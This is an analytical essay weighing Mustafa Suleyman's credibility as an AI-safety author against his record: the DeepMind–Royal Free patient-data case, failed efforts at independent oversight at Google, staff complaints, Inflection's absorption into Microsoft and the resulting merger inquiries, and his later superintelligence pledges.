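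Library Journal objected that *Genesis* presents AI as an unstoppable force, soon to be beyond most people's comprehension, without persuasive or scientific arguments. Its reviewer warned that some readers may feel the book never gets beyond "the realm of hypothesis". Publishers Weekly called it a "warmed-over consideration" of how AI might change the world. These criticisms aren't charges of bias, but they make Schmidt's investments matter more, because a book with so little evidence leaves readers relying on its authors' judgment.

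McCluskey also reviewed this book, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, and found it vague and partly out of date. But he thought it somewhat important because Kissinger's reputation would lead some political and military leaders to take the risks more seriously. He recommended it to people who respect Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of "people connected with tech companies".

That is a shrewd point about persuasion, but Kissinger's name shouldn't reassure those readers as much as it might. He wrote both of his AI books with people connected with technology companies, and he didn't have the technical background to check what they told him. He had also sat on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, so his name on a technology project didn't guarantee that the technology was as described.

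### Reviews that attacked the authors' interests

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman went furthest, in their review of *The Age of AI* for The American Prospect (2021). They considered its intellectual contribution marginal and its political agenda more important. They described the book as part of a "well-funded PR campaign", along with Schmidt's work at NSCAI and the launch of SCSP a month before publication. They argued that the book presents large technology companies' computing power as national infrastructure, proposes spending that would enrich those companies, and makes them seem too important to regulate or break up. Universities would also benefit, they noted, and Huttenlocher runs an MIT college that opened with help from a $350 million gift by the financier Stephen Schwarzman.

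They also said the book contained "product placement" for Google. Most of its examples of AI come from Google or companies Google bought, including Google Translate, the language model BERT, and DeepMind's game-player AlphaZero and protein-folding program AlphaFold. Its Facebook example is a flawed content-moderation system, and its Microsoft example is Tay, a chatbot that became notorious for racist remarks.

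This accusation is more serious because Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock, as Doug Henwood reported in The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*. The company was worth nearly $2 trillion in late 2021, so his holding was worth almost $20 billion. Huttenlocher's Amazon shares were worth only about $3 million.

The Google examples can be explained innocently, since Google and DeepMind produced many of the best-known AI results of the 2010s and any survey written in 2021 would have included many of them. Henwood pointed out that the authors also emphasized GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* (2021) complained about how often they returned to halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI. Those researchers were at MIT, so halicin may not have been an entirely neutral choice either. The unflattering examples from competitors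 are more suspicious, though Tay was a famous failure that many other authors have used.

Whittaker worked at Google until 2019 and helped organize employee protests there. That history matters more for her claims about what the authors were trying to achieve than for her list of examples, which readers can check against the book.

Both magazine reviews single out a passage in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that once AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it may come to seem "perverse" or "negligent". That claim is odd in a warning about AI, and convenient for Schmidt, a Google shareholder. Whittaker and Suchman's main complaint is that the book presents AI as inevitable and regulation as dangerous. Suleyman's critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that he wants regulation because it would suit established companies. Both complaints could be right, since Schmidt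 and Suleyman had different businesses to protect, but each group of critics has to show that the policy would have helped the author's company.

The sharpest review of *The Coming Wave* on Suleyman's interests came from the Center for Genetics and Society. The reviewer put Inflection's value at $4 billion and Suleyman's fortune at roughly half a billion dollars or more, and complained that wealthy technologists think they should "make the decisions as well as the profit". Suleyman writes that private-sector salaries can be ten times those in the public sector. The reviewer replied that nobody in the public sector could legally earn even 1% of his fortune in a career. The reviewer still recommends the book, on the principle "know your enemy", and values it for presenting control over powerful technologies as the essential challenge of the age. The review doesn't identify a proposal in the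 book that would make Inflection money.

Attacks this direct were rare in large newspapers. The publisher's page quotes *The New York Times* on how "intimately familiar" Suleyman is with the AI industry, though a publisher is unlikely to quote criticism. Andrew Hill of the *Financial Times*, discussing that paper's business book prize on Five Books, mentioned Google and DeepMind's role in the technology but didn't treat it as a problem.

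The review aggregator Book Marks classed the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's *Washington Post* review of *The Coming Wave* as a rave. In the review, which was reposted in phpfastnews' *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* (2024), Giansiracusa did criticize Suleyman for highlighting his own efforts to raise the alarm while leaving out many people who had done so for years. He also questioned Suleyman's opposition to distributing AI systems widely, since many experts think openness is the best way to find their flaws. He introduced Suleyman as a co-founder of DeepMind and never mentioned Inflection, which was then promoting what it called "world-class proprietary AI technology" to investors.

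## How does Suleyman's record at DeepMind bear on his credibility?

Others besides Giansiracusa also treated DeepMind as the credential that mattered. Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, stayed on when Google bought it in 2014, and ran its applied projects, including its work in health. His time there also shows how he behaved when his own projects needed outside control, years before he had a book to sell. Critics usually bring up a transfer of hospital records, his failed attempts to put DeepMind under independent oversight, and complaints from staff about how he treated them.

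### The Royal Free records

In 2015 doctors at the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), wanted a quicker way to spot acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind agreed to build an app, later called Streams, that would send an alert to a clinician's phone when a patient's blood tests looked worrying. On 29 September Google signed an agreement with the trust that runs the hospitals. The next month the trust sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and redirected a live feed of new records to the company.

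The records identified about 1.6 million people. In *Prismall v Google UK*, the High Court's judgment in a later lawsuit, Williams (2023) wrote that the records could include names, addresses, ethnic origin and test results, and sometimes notes typed by clinicians. Nobody asked the patients for consent, told them about the transfer or gave them a chance to opt out. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans noted in the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024) that the trust also did not use the legal procedure for sharing confidential records without consent.

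Streams contained no AI. It applied a standard NHS decision tree to changes in a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The episode is therefore evidence of how a project under Suleyman handled sensitive data, not of whether AI is dangerous.

Besides kidney alerts, the agreement covered "diagnosis and decision support" across "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it did not rule out using AI on the records. When DeepMind announced the project in February 2016, it didn't mention how many records it held. The public found out that April from the magazine *New Scientist*. Google replied that DeepMind was only building a kidney app.

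Google and DeepMind still maintain that they used the hospital's records only for Streams, and nobody has shown otherwise. But they had wider ambitions. In October 2015 they applied for ethics approval to study whether machine learning could predict kidney injury and "general patient deterioration", a project they say they never pursued. In January 2016 DeepMind signed a five-year memorandum that envisaged the trust as a key site for developing future products. Powles and Hodson (2017) report in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* that Suleyman told an audience in September 2016 that DeepMind had launched a business to "radically transform" the NHS.

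Julia Powles, a legal scholar at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story, wrote the most detailed critique of the deal. Their main argument concerned "direct care", the rule that British clinicians can share a patient's records without asking when this directly helps to treat that patient, because consent is implied. The trust and DeepMind relied on this rule for everyone in the data. But the trust estimated that kidney injury affected about one in six inpatients, so as many as five-sixths might never need Streams. Some people in the data had left the hospital years before, and some had died. Powles and Hodson argued that the same logic would let DeepMind hold the records of every NHS patient in case one of them someday needed the app.

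They also found that the trust and DeepMind had consulted none of the relevant regulators before the transfer. The only outside check was a computer security form that DeepMind filled in itself. Live tests of Streams began in December 2015, but DeepMind did not register it with the medical devices regulator until August 2016. This is awkward for Suleyman, who later called for licensing. It doesn't make licensing a bad idea, and a critic could reasonably say that it shows why companies like DeepMind need to be licensed.

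### What the regulator and the courts decided

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law. The ICO concluded in *Royal Free* (2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. It had the trust sign an undertaking to put the project on a proper legal basis, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit, but imposed no fine. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that the trust's failure met the legal test for a fine, which required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

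Critics of Suleyman sometimes miss that the ICO ruled against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. The law put most duties on the "data controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and far fewer on a "data processor" that follows the controller's instructions. The ICO treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind could be considered a joint controller, because it was choosing how to store and structure the data with expertise the trust lacked. If they were right, DeepMind shared the legal responsibility. The ICO's ruling went against that view, but it doesn't settle whether the company behaved well.

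Despite the distinction, Suleyman acknowledged that DeepMind had made mistakes. On the day of the ruling, he and Dominic King, a surgeon who worked with him on health, published a response, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017). They wrote that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought of its work as something for clinicians, when it should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to have publicized the project at the start, and noted that DeepMind had since replaced the original agreement and published its contracts with other hospitals.

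The apology is specific by corporate standards. It also roughly follows the eighth step in *The Coming Wave*, which calls for sharing failures quickly and openly, but it came almost two years after the transfer and more than a year after a journalist had revealed the transfer's scale. Suleyman was clearly involved in fixing the problems. When the trust's medical director, Powis (2016), sent out the new agreements for comment that November, he copied Suleyman on the letter.

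The legal arguments went on for another seven years.

| Date | Who | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | ICO | The trust broke data protection law |
| May 2018 | Linklaters, a law firm the trust hired for the audit | The trust did not breach its duty of confidence to patients |
| August 2018 | National Data Guardian, who advises on health data | Testing Streams did not count as direct care, contrary to the audit |
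| July 2019 | ICO | The trust had made the required changes, and the ICO had no outstanding concerns about its current use of the data |
| May 2023 | High Court | A claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients could not succeed |
| December 2024 | Court of Appeal | The High Court was right, though individual patients might have valid claims |

The 2019 decision was more favorable to DeepMind than the company's critics usually acknowledge. In *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. But it rejected the audit's reasoning about confidentiality, which focused on the clinician's conscience instead of on what patients would expect.

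It is still disputed how many patients' records were used in testing Streams. A doctor who helped develop the app testified for Google that the tests accessed the records of only about 200 to 300 patients, while the rest stayed in the database. The ICO's 2017 letter said that 1.6 million people's data had been processed. The Court of Appeal didn't need to settle the point. If Google's figure is right, the tests accessed very few of the records, which is reassuring about privacy but makes it harder to avoid Powles and Hodson's question of why DeepMind needed everyone's records so early.

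Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people in the data. English law allows this kind of action only if everyone represented has the same interest, so the judges had to ask whether even the weakest claim in the group could succeed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) describes the imaginary patient they used to test this. The patient had visited a hospital once, for a condition that wasn't sensitive and wasn't mentioned in the records, had already posted about the visit on social media, and wasn't upset by the transfer. Prismall's case failed because this patient's claim would have failed.

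So the courts neither cleared DeepMind nor found that it had done wrong. Sharp and colleagues said explicitly that their judgment did not address whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if they weren't too late. Defenders who cite the case as a vindication of Suleyman and critics who cite it as proof of misconduct are both reading too much into it.

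### The review panel

DeepMind had also invited nine outsiders to scrutinize its health work. Suleyman and King wrote that it did this long before any criticism from regulators or the press. The panel resembled the outside auditing that Suleyman later recommended in his book, so how it worked in practice bears on his credibility.

In its first report, the panel agreed that the original deal lacked clarity. But it concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor and that any legal problems with the testing were a matter for the hospital, and it declined to comment further on them, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The ICO also considered DeepMind a data processor, but the panel's position kept it out of the most contested question. The reviewers were tougher the following year, when they called "where are they making their money" a crucial question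 and asked DeepMind to specify what data could ever go to Google's parent company, as Science|Business reported.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new health division at Google. It also disbanded the panel, saying that a body designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. DeepMind had promised that the Royal Free data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and Powles accused it of breaking its word. There is no evidence that anyone combined the records with Google accounts, and the hospitals kept control of them, but Streams was about to become a Google product.

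The panel could publish criticism and embarrass the company, but it could not stop the move or prevent its own closure. Voluntary oversight worked, up to a point, while the company wanted it, and this is the part of the Royal Free story that bears most directly on *The Coming Wave*.

### Trying to bind Google

Suleyman had been trying to establish stronger safeguards since DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. The founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a commitment that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. The journalist Parmy Olson, in *Supremacy* (2024), reports that Facebook offered more money but would not agree to an ethics board. If that is right, the founders gave up money for their principles, which is much better evidence of sincerity than a passage in a book.

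The board achieved very little. Walter Isaacson describes its first meeting in *Elon Musk* (2023). Musk hosted it at his rocket company SpaceX in 2015, and the guests included Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and Hoffman, both of whom later invested in Suleyman's start-up. Musk came away thinking that Google did not intend to accept limits, and he helped found OpenAI, a competitor, later that year. The board doesn't seem to have met again in that form. Google never published a list of its members.

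The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal structure. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman recounts several years of work on turning it into what he calls a "global interest company", with a binding social mission and a board of independent trustees separate from the directors who ran the business. Google would still have been able to use the technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Suleyman had left DeepMind by then.

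Google's refusal is easy to understand. It had bought the company outright and was covering its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. DeepMind had no other source of money on that scale, so its founders had little to bargain with. A less flattering explanation for the plan is that the founders wanted more independence from Google, as founders often do whether or not they worry about safety. They could have had both motives, and the public record isn't enough to separate them.

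Google's own attempt to get outside advice on AI ethics went even worse. In March 2019 it announced a council of eight experts, which Suleyman also discusses in the book. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council just over a week after announcing it.

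Suleyman deserves some credit for presenting these efforts as failures, since a more self-serving author would have left them out or blamed everyone else. They also support one of the book's main arguments, that profit makes technology hard to contain. But they weaken the case for his fifth step, which asks businesses to tie profit to a social purpose. He tried to do this for years at one of the richest companies in the world, with allies at the top, and failed. A reader might fairly conclude that his plan depends almost entirely on its government measures, such as licensing and audits with legal force.

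His record on military work is more straightforward. In August 2017 he and Musk were the best-known of 116 company founders who signed an open letter urging the United Nations to protect people from autonomous weapons. The next year Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI. Press accounts describe Suleyman as one of the project's opponents inside the company. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

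This opposition brought him no commercial benefit, and it meant disagreeing with people who controlled his budget. It suggests that he was willing to turn down business on ethical grounds, at least while he was there. The commitments didn't last. *Time* reported in 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles. Suleyman had left Google by then, so he isn't to blame for either. Both are further evidence that a company's promise to restrain itself lasts only as long as its management wants to keep it.

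### The complaints from staff

In August 2019 Bloomberg reported that Suleyman was on leave from DeepMind. The company said only that he was taking time out after ten hectic years. Bloomberg connected the leave with controversy over some of his projects, so at first many people assumed it was about the Royal Free. In December he announced he was moving to Google. A later biography, published with the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI*, gives his new title as vice-president of AI products and AI policy.

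In January 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that Suleyman bullied staff. In a joint statement, Google and DeepMind confirmed the investigation and said that he had undertaken training to address areas of concern and was not managing large teams. Suleyman told the newspaper that he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times not constructive. He apologized "unequivocally" to the people affected.

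The companies and Suleyman have confirmed that much. The lawyer's report is not public, so outsiders cannot know exactly which complaints the inquiry upheld.

The more detailed accusations are less well supported. They come mostly from former employees who anonymously described years of bullying to *The Wall Street Journal* and *Business Insider*. Several gave similar accounts, and people who complain about a powerful executive often have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't check who they are or hear the other side of each incident. The press also reported that DeepMind settled with some of those who complained. Employers settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a dispute, so a settlement shows that a complaint was serious enough to pay for but doesn't prove every detail of it.

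Suleyman's record at DeepMind has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A critic who uses it to dismiss *The Coming Wave* makes the same mistake as a child who dismisses a parent's warning about smoking because the parent smokes.

The complaints bear instead on how much power Suleyman should have. The open sharing of failures he calls for depends on employees feeling able to tell the boss that something is wrong. If staff at DeepMind were afraid of him, some may have kept quiet about other problems. There is no evidence that this happened with the Royal Free records or with any safety issue, so the possibility is only a reason for caution.

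The episode is also informative about Google. After an inquiry serious enough to take him away from managing large teams, the company made him a vice-president responsible for AI policy. The title suggested a promotion to outsiders, who had no way of knowing about the inquiry until journalists reported it more than a year later. The public had also learned about the hospital records from journalists.

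In January 2022, Suleyman went further than his 2021 apology, saying on a podcast hosted by Hoffman that he had "really screwed up" and had been very demanding and relentless. He was more candid than most executives are, but Hoffman was a friend, and the two announced Inflection two months later.

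## Was the move from Inflection to Microsoft consistent with The Coming Wave?

Suleyman, Hoffman and the AI researcher Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in early 2022 and raised $225 million from investors including Microsoft and Suleyman's old colleague Demis Hassabis. In May 2023 they released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion. On 29 June they announced another $1.3 billion, in the round that Gates and Schmidt helped to lead. *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* (Bass, 2024) reports that the round valued the company at $4 billion.

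That day Inflection AI also announced that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The company called this the largest AI cluster in the world and estimated that it would rank second on a standard list of supercomputers.

*The Coming Wave* proposed using scarce chips as a choke point to slow AI down. When it appeared in September, Mustafa Suleyman's company, Inflection, was installing thousands of them. This wasn't quite hypocrisy, because the book proposed restrictions on everyone, and a single start-up that bought fewer chips would mostly have left more for its competitors. Still, a government that took the book's advice would have had to start by restricting companies like Inflection.

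Microsoft was already closely involved with Inflection by then. It had invested in both funding rounds, and part of the $1.3 billion came as cloud computing credit instead of cash, as Reuters reported in Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. It had also given Inflection a line of credit, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

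The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024 containing commitments by Microsoft and Inflection. That month Inflection said publicly that Pi had more than a million daily users. On 19 March, a little over six months after the book came out, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Most of Inflection's staff of about 70 went with them. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees that the division would focus on Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and other consumer products.

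### How the deal worked

Microsoft signed a set of agreements with Inflection rather than buying it. Inflection kept its shareholders and technology but lost most of the people who had built that technology. The CMA lists five parts of the deal and redacts the sums. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gives figures, originally from The Information and Bloomberg, for two of the five parts.

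| Part | What it did | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job offers | Moved almost all of Inflection's staff to Microsoft | Not public |
| Non-exclusive license | Let Microsoft use Inflection's existing technology, which Inflection could still sell to others | $620 million |
| Waiver | Stopped Inflection and its shareholders from making claims against Microsoft over the hiring | $30 million |
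| Line of credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions on spending it | Not public |
| Transition services | Had some of the departed staff help Inflection with engineering for a time | Not public |

Microsoft made its job offers only after it had the waiver. It told the CMA that it needed the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It also said that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

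But $620 million is a lot to pay for that kind of insurance. The technology writer and investor Om Malik pointed out that few developers used Inflection's models, and he called the fee a way around Washington's growing hostility to large technology companies buying start-ups. He inferred this from the price and the circumstances, but the sum does look more like the price of a team than of a software license.

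Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome". According to Silicon UK, first-round investors got 1.5 times their money and second-round investors got 1.1 times. If every investor received those returns, the total would be almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. The figures include the value of the shares that investors kept in a company that had just lost nearly all its staff. For Gates and Schmidt, who had invested in both rounds and endorsed the book, the deal probably did more to prevent a loss than to make them richer.

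Hoffman was on both sides of the deal. He was a co-founder and director of Inflection, a partner at Greylock, which had invested in it, and a director of Microsoft. As Robison pointed out in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection...* (2024), he would almost certainly have had to recuse himself if Microsoft had simply bought the company. Inflection announced that he would stay on its board and didn't mention his seat on Microsoft's.

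Later that year, Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* classed Hoffman as an independent director. He also sat on the board committee that oversees antitrust and responsible AI. "Independent" means independent of Microsoft and its management, which is a narrow definition given that Hoffman co-founded Inflection, the other party to the $650 million deal.

### What happened to Pi

In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company told Pi's users that the service would not change immediately and that its privacy policies would stay the same. But the company was now turning to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. In May, White still claimed in *Redefining the Future of AI* (2024) that Pi had more than a million daily users.

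In August White announced a limit on messages for free users of Pi. He explained in *The Future of Pi* that unlimited use would divert resources from the product he was preparing for businesses. He told Axios that some people were sending many messages a minute for hours at a time (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). These heavy users were presumably the ones who most liked Pi as a companion.

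White also let users export their conversations and take them to a competitor, which few companies do voluntarily. By August 2025 Inflection AI was offering services to online shops that use Shopify. It updated its *Privacy Policy* in August 2026, so it was still operating more than two years after its founders left. But the people who had set out to build "a personal AI for everyone" were now doing that work at Microsoft.

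Inflection also had more computing power than it needed, and Silicon UK reported that the company was trying to offload some of it. The CMA found that Microsoft had taken over computing clusters as well as staff, though the published decision doesn't include the number of chips.

### The merger inquiries

Britain's CMA had to decide whether a deal like this could count as a merger. Microsoft argued that it couldn't, because Inflection's employees had resigned individually, no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still controlled its own technology.

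The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that models go out of date quickly, so the team that improves them is the core of the business. Inflection's former staff had continued at least their consumer work at Microsoft, and Microsoft gained more by hiring them as a team than it could have by recruiting the same number of people separately. In the CMA's view, the team and its know-how would have been enough to make the deal a merger even without the license.

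British law also sets a minimum size for mergers that the CMA can review. Inflection's British revenue was too small to qualify, so the CMA used web traffic instead. It counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. Together, Copilot, ChatGPT and Pi received between 60% and 70% of British visits to 14 leading chatbots in February 2024, with Pi contributing at most five percentage points.

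On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had been such a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, a long way behind the ninth, and wasn't gaining ground. Most competitors who answered the CMA's questions didn't know Inflection's product well. Some potential business customers had looked at its models, but none found them more attractive than established alternatives. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *UK Merger Control* (2024), described the decision as the first published by any competition authority on an "acquihire", a deal in which a company takes on a start-up's team instead of buying the start-up.

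The CMA's decision makes it hard to describe the move as an ordinary job change, since Suleyman took a working business with him. But it also weakens the accusation that he gave Microsoft a serious competitor. Critics who cite the merger finding should also mention why the CMA cleared the deal.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation in June 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid an antitrust review, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*. Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC* explains that the FTC could seek a fine or suspend the transaction during its investigation if it decided that Microsoft should have reported the deal. Microsoft said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

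The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any outcome of its inquiry into the Inflection deal. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) reported in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that the agency was continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in March 2025. The FTC opened that investigation in the last days of the Biden administration, months after it began looking at Inflection, and progress in it isn't a ruling on the Inflection deal. The suspicion that Microsoft designed the deal to escape review remains unproven in the United States.

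### Did the public benefit status bind anyone?

The fifth step in *The Coming Wave* is to create companies that tie profit to a social purpose, and Inflection was Suleyman's attempt at one. In *An Inflection point* (2023), Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan wrote that they made it a public benefit corporation because "a responsible, safety-first approach matters more than ever". They said this legally obliged them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and a stated purpose of using AI to improve "human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and working for the common good.

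That obligation is weaker than it sounds. The founders' description closely follows the law of Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate. Assuming Inflection is a Delaware company, its directors had to balance the three interests, but the law let them decide how. A court will normally accept their decision if they were well informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it. The company has to report to shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

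Pi's users couldn't have sued even if the directors had ignored them. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. A shareholder might have had an argument, because Suleyman was about to work for Microsoft and Hoffman sat on its board, so it wasn't clear that either was disinterested. But the shareholders were receiving the money. They had also waived their claims against Microsoft over the hiring, although the waiver, as the CMA describes it, didn't necessarily cover claims against Inflection's own directors. No such lawsuit is publicly known.

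The public benefit duty applied to Inflection's directors. It didn't stop employees from resigning, and it didn't bind them at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no equivalent purpose in its charter. Inflection kept its status, and White still described it as a public benefit company two months after the founders left. He also attributed the export of Pi conversations to that status, so it may have had some influence on how the company treated its users, though it had no visible effect on whether the team stayed.

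Inflection's founders called public benefit corporations "a modest step in the right direction" and admitted that such companies still had many of the limitations of ordinary ones. Suleyman had particular reason to know how modest the step was, because at DeepMind he had spent years asking Google for a binding mission and independent trustees. At Inflection he was a founder and the chief executive, and no parent company could refuse him, but the founders mentioned no such trustees when they described its structure.

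Suleyman may have thought that investors wouldn't provide more than a billion dollars on those terms. If so, he faced the same difficulty that had defeated him at Google. Inflection kept to its purpose only while it could afford to, which was about two years.

### Concentrated power

Suleyman also warns in the book that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a few enormous companies, some of which may rival governments. Six months later he joined one of the world's largest companies, which is awkward for him, especially because Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who has received research funding from Google and Microsoft, told Hu and Varghese that Inflection would be "a shell of its former self" and that the deal could look like an effort to reduce competition.

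Microsoft gained almost no market share, but it did gain a group of people who could train a large model from scratch, separate from its arrangement with OpenAI. Inflection's latest model performed about as well as many competitors' on standard tests. Two competitors told the CMA that Inflection's main strengths were its engineers and managers. Inflection had also been independent of the large technology companies, as one of the two pointed out, so there was one fewer such company after March 2024.

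That independence was always partial, because so much of Inflection's money came from Microsoft and Nvidia. Concentration is also only one of the dangers in *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman is at least as worried that powerful AI will spread to too many people, and governments can probably inspect a handful of large companies more easily than dozens of small ones. On that view, folding a struggling laboratory into an established company could even help with containment. But this defense would justify almost any merger between AI companies, and accepting it would greatly weaken the book's warning about corporate power.

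### Suleyman's reasons

Suleyman explained the move in commercial terms. He told Bass that Pi had attracted investors and a million daily users but Inflection had not found an effective business model. Meanwhile Nadella, whom he had known for years, asked him to come to Microsoft. He said the world already had plenty of leading models and the real challenge was to turn them into products.

Suleyman also said, after Bass recalled the hospital records and the complaints from DeepMind's staff in her article, that his earlier experience had taught him how much users' trust matters. But in her account he didn't present the move as a way to make AI safer. His answer is more believable because he could easily have made that claim, which would have fit *The Coming Wave* and flattered him more.

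Inflection had a real financial problem, since computing power is among the largest costs of developing a model and Pi was free. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to bring in enough to pay for new models, because Pi had so few users. In the months before the deal, Inflection had been talking to several investors about raising more money. It is not public whether any of them would have agreed, but they would have been funding a chatbot that had a small, static market share and competed with Google and OpenAI.

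His defenders can also appeal to the book itself. In its fourth step, The Coming Wave urges critics to build technology instead of complaining about it from outside, and building at the frontier now takes more money than most start-ups can raise. At Microsoft, Suleyman would report directly to Nadella and oversee AI in Windows, Bing and the Edge browser. A careful decision about one of those products could affect far more people than anything he did with Pi. If he had stayed at Inflection on principle and run out of money, his staff might have left for other large companies anyway, under leaders who did not share his concerns.

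This is a good defense of taking the job, but it is less convincing as proof that he had no alternative, because Inflection survived by selling to businesses. In the CMA's decision, a party whose name is redacted says Inflection had considered such a plan before the deal. But Suleyman wanted to do something the CMA has also redacted, and Inflection then decided the deal was the right choice because it could concentrate on its product for businesses. Elsewhere in the decision, a party whose name is also redacted says the deal let the team realize "their personal ambitions" and continue working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money. Inflection couldn't afford to keep building Pi at the frontier, but it could exist as a smaller and duller company, which Suleyman evidently didn't want to run.

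Nothing in *The Coming Wave* obliged Suleyman to turn down Microsoft. He never promised to stay independent or to avoid large companies, and he had already spent years at Google. Readers also can't tell much from the move about whether he believed his warnings, since Nadella's offer would have tempted any chief executive with no business model, sincere or not.

The argument about influence is harder to accept from Suleyman than from most people, because he had already tried to gain influence that way at Google. There, he and DeepMind's other founders at least started with promises about ethics and military use, and even those didn't last. None of the five parts of the Microsoft deal, as the CMA describes them, deals with safety or outside oversight. The redacted text may include such a commitment, but neither Suleyman nor Microsoft is known to have mentioned him asking for one in March 2024.

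## Has Suleyman acted on his own proposals at Microsoft?

Suleyman made his best-known promises about safety at Microsoft after November 2025, when he began trying to build superintelligence there. Until then he had mainly run consumer products such as Copilot. An agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a person can. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

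### From Copilot to superintelligence

On 6 November 2025, with the restrictions ending, he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with himself in charge. (MAI stands for Microsoft AI.) His job changed too, though it's hard to say exactly when. A month later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) still called him the company's consumer AI chief. By September 2026, Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, described him as the executive who leads AI model development, as does Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*

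Suleyman announced seven models that his group had built at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. They included MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, and MAI-Code-1, which writes software for the programming site GitHub. Others handle images, voices and transcription. Suleyman was able to do this kind of work at Microsoft after Inflection ran short of money for it.

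Suleyman calls his goal "humanist superintelligence". According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, he promised systems that would be controllable, subordinate to people and limited in what they can do. Cloud Wars quotes him as rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI" and putting human interests ahead of faster innovation. He made a more specific pledge in his Bloomberg interview, saying Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He called this "kind of a novel position in the industry".

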